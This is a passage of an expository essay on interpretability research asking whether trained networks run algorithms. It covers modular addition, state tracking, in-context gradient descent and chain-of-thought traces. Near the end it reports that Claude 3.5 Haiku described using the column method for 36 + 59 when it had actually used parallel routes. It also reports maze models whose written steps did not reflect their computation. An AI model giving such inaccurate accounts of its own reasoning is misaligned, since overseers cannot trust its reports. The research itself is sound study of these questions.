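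This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime, but McCracken's team say that networks do something similar. At k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle. A unit that responds to the correct answer also responds a little less strongly to the numbers 8 above and below it, and less again to those 16 above and below. Each frequency picks out a loose family of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that belongs strongly to all of them. The team predict mathematically that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed this pattern, including ones without attention. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that pick out exact families.

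McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm, meaning a template that allows different implementations. They compare it with breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can write with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza would then differ as two breadth-first search programs do.

This is a choice about how much detail to include, like treating Euclid's subtractions and the remainder method as one algorithm. The template does exclude some methods, such as a lookup table. But we can't predict from it that 3 and 6 should be harder than 1 and 1 for a network that averages. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong also requires the more detailed description.

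Several of the same researchers later challenged the detailed description too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at the feed-forward units before ReLU. Earlier work had found that each unit's activation at this point is usually close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. They prove that if the shifts φ and φ′ are equal, the units of one frequency jointly represent the Pizza's average. If the shifts are independent, the units keep the two angles separately. The units don't represent the angle of the sum in either case, although the Clock should have produced it by this point.

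In hundreds of trained networks with ordinary or fixed attention, the shifts were mostly close to equal. Moisescu-Pareja's team also analyzed two networks that Zhong's team had released, one of each type. For the frequency they examined in the supposed Clock, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the activations, and the points formed the same disc of averages as in the Pizza.

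If they are right, the claim that attention does the multiplying is wrong, but Nanda's measurements can still be correct. Nanda and colleagues found the products after ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates terms containing products. The terms for cos(w(a + b)) could therefore appear in the activations whether attention had multiplied the inputs or only added them. The differences Zhong's team measured would still need explaining, and statistical tests still find a slight difference between networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention. Yip's second term suggests one explanation, since two networks could both average their inputs and then even out their scores to different degrees.

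Researchers haven't settled on one account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the trigonometric identities as the algorithm recovered from these networks, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still says that Nanda's network runs the Clock. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) presents three idealised networks without attention. One uses cosine waves, another uses square waves, and the third uses square waves at the input and cosine waves at the output. The paper proves that all three almost certainly reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine weights. We therefore can't tell from accuracy which of these idealised networks best describes a trained one.

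Researchers can read every weight and run every input, so the disagreement isn't due to missing data. Part of it is about facts that more experiments could settle, such as whether the network has the angle of the sum before the feed-forward layer. The rest is about how much detail belongs in a description of an algorithm, which the weights don't determine.

### Multiplication and shuffles

Similar disputes have arisen over related tasks, such as multiplication mod p. Networks trained on it at first seemed to lack the simple pattern found in addition, because they appeared to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this impression came from listing the numbers in their usual order. When p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. Since 3⁶ is 1, this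 equals 3³, which is 6, the value of 4 × 5 mod 7. Multiplying numbers thus amounts to adding their exponents. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals that the network uses only a few frequencies. Someone who had analysed it only in the usual order could have concluded that it had no simple procedure.

Modular addition is one example of group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, since doing one shuffle after another gives a third. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks handle every group by turning its members into matrices, multiplying the matrices and finding the answer that matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them amounts to adding angles. Their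 formula fit modular addition much better than other groups. It accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the scores of the networks they trained on addition mod 113, but only 59% in one network trained on five-card shuffles.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on shuffles and found a different procedure. It uses cosets, which are families of shuffles, such as all those that move the first card to third place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth place, the two together move the first card to fifth place. With enough facts like this, a network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues say this refutes the claim that all such networks use the matrix procedure. They also count it as support for their own template,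 since the loose families in modular addition are a broader version of cosets.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Chughtai's and Stander's teams each had evidence for their accounts. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared rival accounts by how much each one helps to prove about a network. The method comes from Gross and others. Running a small network on every input always proves how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't explain how the network works. A correct explanation should allow a proof from the weights that takes less computation. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, a quick proof will guarantee little or nothing about the network's accuracy.

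In Yip's networks, the feed-forward layer receives 128 activations and has 512 units, so 65,536 weights lead into it. Checking these weights on all 3,481 pairs of inputs takes about 228 million multiplications. Yip and colleagues wanted a proof in which the number of operations grew only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which here is about 69,000. They achieved this by treating the layer as an integral, which let them bound the error for every pair with one calculation. The proof guaranteed a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The true error is much lower, at 3% to 5%, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures part of what the layer does.

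Wu's team found that the accounts by Chughtai's and Stander's teams both left much of the networks' internal structure undescribed. Wu's team proposed a more complete explanation that combined the two accounts, and used it to prove guarantees for a large share of their networks. Many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit the explanation. The test can therefore separate networks that follow a proposed procedure from those that perform the same task another way.

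Proofs also offer some protection against alignment maps that do the computation attributed to the network. If a map contains most of the solution, checking the proof takes a lot of computation, because the map has to be checked too. This protection doesn't require restricting the maps to linear ones in advance.

But wrong explanations do worse on this test than incomplete ones, and the test may not single out one explanation. A weak guarantee may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that nobody has found a better proof, as the gap between Yip's guarantee and the true error shows. Two explanations could also support equally good guarantees, especially if one describes the same calculation in less detail. The proof starts from the weights, but it is about the network's outputs. To find out whether the network takes a particular step, such as forming the angle of the sum before the feed-forward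 layer, someone still has to look for that step inside the network.

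## Algorithms with many steps: state machines and gradient descent

Modular addition takes the same few steps whatever the inputs, but many algorithms repeat a step for every new piece of input. A program that follows a chess game updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board, so after 80 moves it has made 80 updates in a row. A transformer with 12 layers can't do this in a single pass if each layer makes one update. If it still gives the right board after every move, it must be using a different method. Computer scientists may still say that it simulates the program, because some definitions of simulation require only that the states be correct.

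### Proofs about what transformers can do

In 2021, Pérez and others proved that transformers are Turing complete, which means that for any Turing machine, there are weights with which a transformer simulates it. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) point out in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that such proofs typically assume very high or even infinite precision. Their transformer runs in a loop, like Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's, and has at most 13 layers. The prompt contains a program, its data and some working space, and each pass carries out one instruction. A typical instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. The transformer is therefore an interpreter, and it can run long programs without extra layers.

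Ordinary language models don't loop in this way, but they can write intermediate symbols and read them back before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t symbols. It can simulate any finite-state machine if the number of symbols grows in proportion to the length of the input. Without intermediate symbols, a transformer of fixed size can't simulate all finite-state machines on inputs of every length, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The proofs use a somewhat idealised transformer, in which each attention head divides its attention equally among some positions and ignores the rest.

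A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored value, so implementing an algorithm of t steps through one can take a chain of thought of about t² symbols. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that doesn't go through a Turing machine. The transformer records each change to memory as an address and a value, and reads a memory cell by finding the latest entry with that address. It can then run a textbook method such as Dijkstra's algorithm with an overhead per step that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

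A transformer with the weights from any of these last three constructions would carry out an algorithm's steps in order, computing each from the stored result of the one before. But the theorems show only that such weights exist, not that training finds them. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

### Three ways to track parity

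Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study machines with a finite set of states. A rule δ gives each new state from the old one and the next input:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t inputs and σ_t is the t-th input. A Rubik's cube is such a machine if its arrangements are the states and the turns are the inputs. By their definition, a network simulates the machine on inputs of length T if it outputs the right list of states for every possible list of T inputs.

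This is less demanding than step-for-step simulation, because it doesn't matter how the network finds each state. It is output imitation in which the output includes every intermediate state.

A simple example is the parity machine, which has two states, 0 and 1, and starts in 0. An input of 1 flips the state, and an input of 0 leaves it alone. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, it goes through the following states:

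| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| State | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The state is 1 exactly when the number of ones so far is odd. A transformer can therefore find all eight states with a single layer. At every position at the same time, the attention counts the ones up to that point, and the feed-forward part works out whether the count is odd. The layer computes the last state from the count of 4, without using the state at position 7.

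Another method combines inputs in blocks. Each input produces a change, which for parity is either "flip" or "leave", and two changes in a row amount to a single change. For example, two flips amount to "leave". In the first round, every position combines its own change with that of the position before it. In the second, it combines the result with the one from two places back, and in the third with the one from four places back. Writing 1 for "flip" and 0 for "leave", the rounds give:

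| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matches the machine's states. The blocks double in length each round, so 100 inputs need seven rounds and 1,000 need ten.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs. They focus on shortcuts without enormously wide layers, since a wide enough network could store the answer to every possible input. They prove that every machine with finitely many states has a shortcut that works by combining blocks. A large class of machines, called solvable machines, also has shortcuts with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Parity needs only one layer. A machine that moves left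 and right along a line with a wall at each end needs two, because a transformer can compute the position from the last time the machine was at a wall. For machines outside this class, such as one that tracks shuffles of five cards, the number of layers has to grow with the input's length, unless the conjecture behind Merrill and Sabharwal's limit is false.

### Changing one stored state

An experimenter can tell these methods apart by changing one stored state and checking whether the later ones follow. Suppose she changes the state at position 4 from 1 to 0. In the network that counts, this means changing the count from 3 to 2. In the network that combines blocks, she changes the result after round 2, which at position 4 already covers all four bits. The networks then output:

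| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Updating step by step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every later state changes with step-by-step updating, and none changes with counting. With blocks, the state at position 8 changes because it uses the result from position 4, but the states at positions 5, 6 and 7 stay the same because they use the results from positions 1, 2 and 3.

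All three networks simulate the parity machine by Liu's definition. But if running the machine requires each state to cause the next, as it does on Chalmers's account, only the network that updates step by step runs it. So a network can simulate an algorithm, in a sense that computer scientists use in proofs, without running it.

The counting network only simulates the parity machine, but it still computes parity. It does so by running a different algorithm, which counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd.

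### What trained networks do with state machines

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. The inputs were 100 steps long, and training used at most a million sequences, far too few to cover the possible inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. A network with 16 layers can't make 100 updates at one per layer, so the successful networks presumably used shortcuts. Liu and colleagues don't claim that these were the shortcuts in their proofs, but for the machine with walls, they found attention heads that picked out the last visit to each wall.

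For parity, the errors suggest that the networks count the ones. They did worse when ones were more or less common than in training, and their accuracy depended on how many ones a sequence contained. A network that counts would make such errors because it has to learn separately which totals are odd. Fewer than one in a million random 100-bit sequences have 75 or more ones, so the network would rarely if ever see such totals in training. A network that updated the state step by step would need to learn only the four combinations of state and input, and would have seen each many times. But this evidence comes from outputs, and Liu's team offer counting as one possible explanation.

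The transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, made no mistakes in either test. Liu's team also trained transformers to write out each state and to attend mostly to recent ones, which led them to update step by step. These transformers made no mistakes in either test.

Long inputs are still hard for large models. *StateBench*, a set of tests from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), includes problems in which a variable's new value depends on its old one, as in parity. None of the pretrained models in the study, including closed frontier models, reliably solved even the solvable problems of this kind. This is evidence against the idea that the models reliably apply the machine's rule at every step, though it doesn't show which procedure they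 use.

### Two procedures for tracking shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow shuffles of three or five objects and give the order after each shuffle, then looked inside the networks. The sequences were 100 shuffles long, and most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million weights. They worked out in advance what four possible procedures would look like inside a network: updating step by step, finding the answer in a fixed number of layers, combining blocks, and a mixture that uses parity.

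One of their tests, called prefix patching, resembles changing a stored state. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. In one layer of the second run, they overwrote the activations at the first few positions with those from the first run, and checked whether the model gave its answer from the first run. If the model updated the order once per layer, they would have to overwrite one more position with each layer. If it combined blocks, the number of positions would double with each layer, because the effect of the first shuffle would reach position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three.

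In some models, the number did roughly double with each layer. Li, Guo and Andreas call this procedure the associative algorithm, because it relies on the fact that regrouping a series of shuffles doesn't change the result.

Other models also used parity. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders. Even shuffles produce three of them, and odd shuffles produce the other three. So a model that has counted the odd shuffles can first rule out half of the orders, and it then combines blocks to choose among the rest. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the parity-associative algorithm, and several kinds of evidence distinguish it from the associative one. One kind comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's activations.

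| Evidence | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix patching | Longer and longer prefixes stop mattering with depth | In middle layers, patching too short a prefix gives orders with the wrong parity |
| Probes for parity | Fail, or succeed only at the last layer | Succeed from early layers on |
| Attention | No heads that pick out odd shuffles | Early heads that attend to odd shuffles |
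| Longer sequences | Order and parity fail at the same length | Order fails at a shorter length than parity |
| Training | Order and parity improve together | The model learns parity first |

No model showed signs of updating the order step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas say the patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each procedure, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated.

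Prefix patching also replaces everything at the first few positions, so it shows how far the effect of the first shuffle has travelled, but not in what form. A more specific test would change only the combined shuffle stored at position 4 and check that the order changes at position 8 but not at positions 5, 6 and 7, as in the parity example. Even so, the close agreement between five kinds of evidence would be hard to explain if the models didn't use something close to these procedures.

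The task doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns. Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed the algorithm. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they had not, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Li, Guo and Andreas could also get models to use parity by first training them to predict it, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. The associative models generally performed better on longer sequences.

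These models learned one artificial task, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same procedures to follow situations described in ordinary text.

### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

State machines have exact steps, so it is fairly clear what a network would have to store to run one. Gradient descent, an algorithm for fitting a formula to data, is a harder case. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose that a transformer does this by running gradient descent on the examples as it processes the prompt.

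Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The task is to find a weight w such that y = wx fits the pairs, and then to predict y for x = 3. The weight 2 fits both pairs, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from a guess, here w = 0, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences, its slope at w = 0 is

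(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.0. (Von Oswald's team divide the error by the number of pairs, which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate.)

A single attention layer can reach the same prediction. Von Oswald's team use linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning the scores into shares that add up to one. The layer multiplies the query by each x to get the scores, 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then weights the y values by these scores and adds them, giving 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies by 0.1 to get 3.0. Gradient descent combines the pairs into an updated weight, 1, before it uses the query. The layer uses the query first, so it never calculates that weight, though the two results always agree.

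Whether the layer takes a step of gradient descent therefore seems to depend on whether the updated weight has to occur. But whether it occurs can vary for the same linear attention layer, because a programmer can change the order in which a computer does the multiplications. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the layer as first gathering the examples into a summary and then combining the summary with the query. In the example, the summary is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, which becomes the updated weight once the learning rate is applied. The network's learned weights are the same for both orders. It would be strange if only one order made the layer run gradient descent, although someone who insists on the intermediate value would have to accept that.

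A network with more layers has to keep a record of its progress. In the construction by von Oswald's team, each layer subtracts the current prediction from every y, so the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer uses these pairs as its data. It adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. The second step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weight from 1 to 1.5, which also gives 4.5.

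The network stores what remains to be explained instead of the weight. To imitate changing the weight from 1 to 2, an experimenter would have to set both remaining y values to 0 and the prediction to 6. If she changed only one of these values, the network would be in a state that matched no single weight. In normal operation, the network in this construction follows gradient descent exactly, but it also has possible states that gradient descent lacks. An alignment map has to treat the y values and the prediction as a group that represents the weight. This map is simple and contains none of the later steps, so it avoids the problem with maps that perform the network's computation themselves.

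### Do trained networks use it?

Unlike the expressivity theorems, this construction closely matches some trained networks. Von Oswald's team trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples, each with ten input numbers. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. Once the team corrected for scale, the trained weights also agreed with the construction's, and a network with the average of the two sets did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

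That is unusually strong evidence because it covers the network's weights as well as its outputs, but it comes from a very simple network. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent and matched GD++, a variant that also adjusts the inputs at each step. For a network with five separate layers, von Oswald's team got a close match only after fitting ten extra numbers, and averaging the network's weights with the construction's gave worse results. The match was also weaker with the standard form of attention.

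Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in standard transformers with 12 layers. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, they argue that these networks behave more like Newton's method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error, while second-order methods also use how quickly the slope changes. With one input number per example, Newton's method looks for a number M close to 1/S, where S is the sum of the squared x values, and improves it with the rule

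new M = 2M − M × S × M.

The weight is then M times the sum of the products of x and y. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and the sum of the products is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the two methods reach the same weights, but at very different speeds:

| Weight | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 | 1.99997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient descent steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

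Fu's team used this difference in speed to compare the methods. They trained a new output stage for each layer to read a prediction from it, then looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors were most similar to that prediction's errors. From about the third layer to the ninth, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of its steps. It needed 2,000 steps on problems where the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which are hard for gradient descent. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations on these problems.

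This is good evidence against the idea that each layer takes one ordinary step of gradient descent. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, fits similarly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformers approximate some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method with one iteration per layer, plus eight extra layers. The trained networks made the equivalent of about three iterations of progress per layer, so they can't simply have learned that construction. The comparison is between predictions, but it includes predictions from partway through the network. These are more informative than final answers, because every successful method ends up close to the same best fit.

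The two findings don't contradict each other, because the networks were different. The algorithms may also be less distinct than they seem. Fu's team note that Vladymyrov and others later found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method and converges at a similar rate.

Recent work has added more candidates. In the example, the best weight is 10/5, so a network could also get it by dividing. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) studies how linear attention can approximate this direct solution, and notes that gradient descent in effect divides by repeated multiplication and addition. For sorting examples into classes, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a version of gradient descent based on the similarity between examples, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*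 (2026) proposes one that adjusts the step for the size of the slope.

The last of these papers also cites experiments from 2024 that count against an exact match with any standard algorithm. Researchers altered the examples in a prompt to mislead a transformer. The altered examples often failed to mislead the standard algorithms, or even other transformers trained from different random weights. Two systems running exactly the same algorithm should be misled by the same examples. The transformers could still have used similar procedures that differed on unusual inputs.

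There is less reason to think that large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Dai and others concluded from experiments with language tasks that in-context learning resembles training by gradient descent, but Shen and others disputed this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). Von Oswald's team restrict their findings to small transformers and simple problems. With number pairs, researchers agree on what the weight and the error are, so they know what to look for in the activations. If a prompt instead contains three English words with their French translations and a fourth word to translate, someone who says that the model runs gradient descent must first specify which quantity it adjusts and which error it reduces.

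## Algorithms and reasoning written out as text

When a language model answers at once, researchers have to look for its procedure in the activations. Many models now write out steps before they answer, and these steps may show the procedure. If a model writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1; 2 + 3 + 1 = 6; the answer is 62", most readers will conclude that it added in columns. They may be right, if the written carry does the same job as the lever in the brass adding machine. But the model may have found 62 some other way and written the steps only because steps often come before answers in its training text.

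### Text as memory

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she forgets everything that has happened since she came in. Before each reset, she can read the board and add one word. She has to write down anything she wants to use later, but not how she worked it out, and her abbreviations may mislead anyone else who reads them.

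A language model is in a similar position because it writes one short piece of text, or token, at a time. If S_k is the text after k new tokens and M is the network, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means attaching the new token to the end. Only the text carries information from one token to the next. (Computers usually keep some of the activations to save time, but these contain nothing that the network couldn't work out again from the text.) Levy's team therefore regard the tokens before an answer as the stored state of a computation, and not as an explanation of it.

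They illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so the last of these is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A program could print each number, then read back the list to work out the next one. It would need the printed numbers, but someone who saw only the list wouldn't learn how the program got from 14 to 42. The program could also add 10 to every number before printing it and subtract 10 after reading it back. The list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would work just as well.

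The same list also fits a different algorithm, which gets 42 from 14 alone by multiplying by 18 and dividing by 6. To find out which method a program uses, someone could change the printed 5 to a 6 just before the last step. A program that adds up the products would then print 44, while one that uses only the previous number would still print 42. Researchers use the same kind of test on activations, which are much harder to edit than text. But the test is only simple if the program uses the printed symbols with the meaning a reader would give them, and in the list that begins with 11 it doesn't.

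### Traces of A* search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which a computer can check every written step. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using records of the search algorithm A*. A* keeps a list of the cells it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps still to go. When it reaches the goal, it reads off the path that led there.

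In these mazes, the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. A cell three steps from the start, with the goal two cells to the right and four up, would score 3 + 6 = 9. The training text for each maze contained a line for every cell that A* added to its list or finished with, followed by the correct path. The models, with about 380 million weights, learned to write both the lines and the path.

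Valmeekam's team then checked the models' traces with a program that followed each line and rejected the trace at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall. The program also rejected a trace if the search led to a different path from the one the model gave. A model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. Another model, trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, solved 56.2% of such mazes, and only 81.1% of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

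These numbers alone are weak evidence against the view that the models ran A*. A trace can contain hundreds of steps, and a model that made one slip and recovered would fail the check, though a pupil who did the same in a long calculation would still have been following the method. The change in validity with trace length is stronger evidence. In a separate experiment, the training traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct paths had a valid trace, but this fell to 61.7% on mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 51.8% on those that needed up to 4,500. If the model had run A* with the same small chance of a slip at every token, the share should have fallen only to roughly 80%.

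A* also works in any maze, while the models failed on some kinds. In one test, the model trained on mazes without loops solved none of the 1,000 cave-like mazes. In another, it had to cross a grid with no walls in the way. It gave a correct path in 5 of 100 cases and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

For their most surprising experiment, Valmeekam's team shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but between them stood the record of a search through some other maze. The table shows the share of mazes that the models solved:

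| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | From the same maze | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did as well as the other models or better on these mazes. They can't have found their paths by carrying out A* in the text. They must have computed them in their activations, by a procedure the experiment doesn't identify.

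Levy and colleagues note that each extra token slightly increases the amount of computing a transformer can do, whatever the token is, which may help explain why even an irrelevant trace helps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra text may work like a helpful addition to the prompt, which needn't mean anything to a person. As they shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered, so they think that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

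However, the models trained on shuffled traces are different networks from those trained on proper ones. Their success shows that a network can solve mazes without a relevant trace, but a network that learned from proper traces might still rely on them. There is better evidence about one network of the second kind, because Valmeekam's team trained it further, rewarding it for correct paths. This model had learned from mazes with scattered walls. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, so most of its correct answers now followed a search that contained a mistake. The model trained on mazes without loops also improved, but its traces stayed about 98% valid. Testing whether it used them would require altering a trace halfway through and checking whether the path changed to match. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only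 that written steps can lack their apparent meaning, not that they always do.

### Written steps that carry the computation

In other tasks, models do better when they write out the right steps. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, asked several models of the time, including GPT-4, to predict what short programs would output without running them on a computer. In one of their programs, each line changes one of three stored values:

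| Line | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| a1 += a2 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 = a2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| a0 −= a0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| a1 = a0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| a0 −= a2 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

A model that writes out this table can work out each row from the one above. But nothing that happens to a1 affects the final value of a0, so a model could skip two of the five lines and still answer 6. La Malfa's team tested programs with such shortcuts and found that GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B could use them.

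On programs like this one, most errors came when a model gave the final result but no trace. With GPT-4, La Malfa and colleagues saw this in more than 95% of cases. That fits the view that the written values store what the model needs for the next line, but it doesn't prove it, because whatever led a model to skip the trace may also have caused the error. The researchers therefore instructed the models to go through the program line by line and write down each instruction's result. GPT-4 became more accurate, while LLaMA3-70B stayed the same or got slightly worse.

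La Malfa's team asked GPT-3.5 to carry out particular sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. With longer lists, it often stopped following the algorithm and wrote the numbers in order, usually correctly. They call this "lazy execution". With less common algorithms, the model followed the expected steps but made mistakes even on short lists. Someone who checked only whether the lists ended up in order would have scored the model highest when it wasn't running the algorithm at all. GPT-3.5 is now old, and newer models may follow the algorithms more reliably.

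*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested removing everything from the written steps except numbers and symbols. For 23 × 45, a model might normally explain in sentences that it multiplies 23 by 5 to get 115, multiplies 23 by 40 to get 920, and then adds the results. Only the calculations would remain. This had little effect on performance, so the connecting words apparently contributed little to reaching the answer.

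The researchers also replaced whole numbers in the steps with single tokens that people can't read. This worked better than ordinary digits for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another task with larger stored numbers. So the steps can store intermediate results in a form that people can't read. That doesn't count against saying that a model runs an algorithm, since people can't read a calculator's voltages either.

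The maze and multiplication experiments are compatible, because a network only has to store intermediate results in the text if it can't get the answer without them. The transformer that Li, Svete and others constructed to run Dijkstra's algorithm stores its results in the text. The models with shuffled maze traces evidently had some other way to find a path. We can therefore say that a model and its text together run an algorithm if the written results are right and later ones depend on earlier ones as the algorithm requires, but not merely because the steps appear in the text.

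### A method used and a method described

Models can also describe their steps after they have answered, but the description may not match what happened inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes, one of which estimated the total while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Only one number close to the estimate ends in 5, so the two results together gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the column method.

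The description gives a correct way to get 95, but the model didn't get it that way. The description also came after the answer, so it couldn't have contributed to it. Someone could fairly say that the model only simulated the column method, meaning that it imitated the method's output and could recite its steps. But the model still added the numbers, using a different algorithm.

If someone had asked the same model to work in columns and write each step before answering, the written carry might well have determined the tens digit. The network and the text would then have run the column method together, even if the network used its parallel routes for the small sums. A model may therefore run one algorithm for 36 + 59 when it answers at once and another when it writes out the steps.

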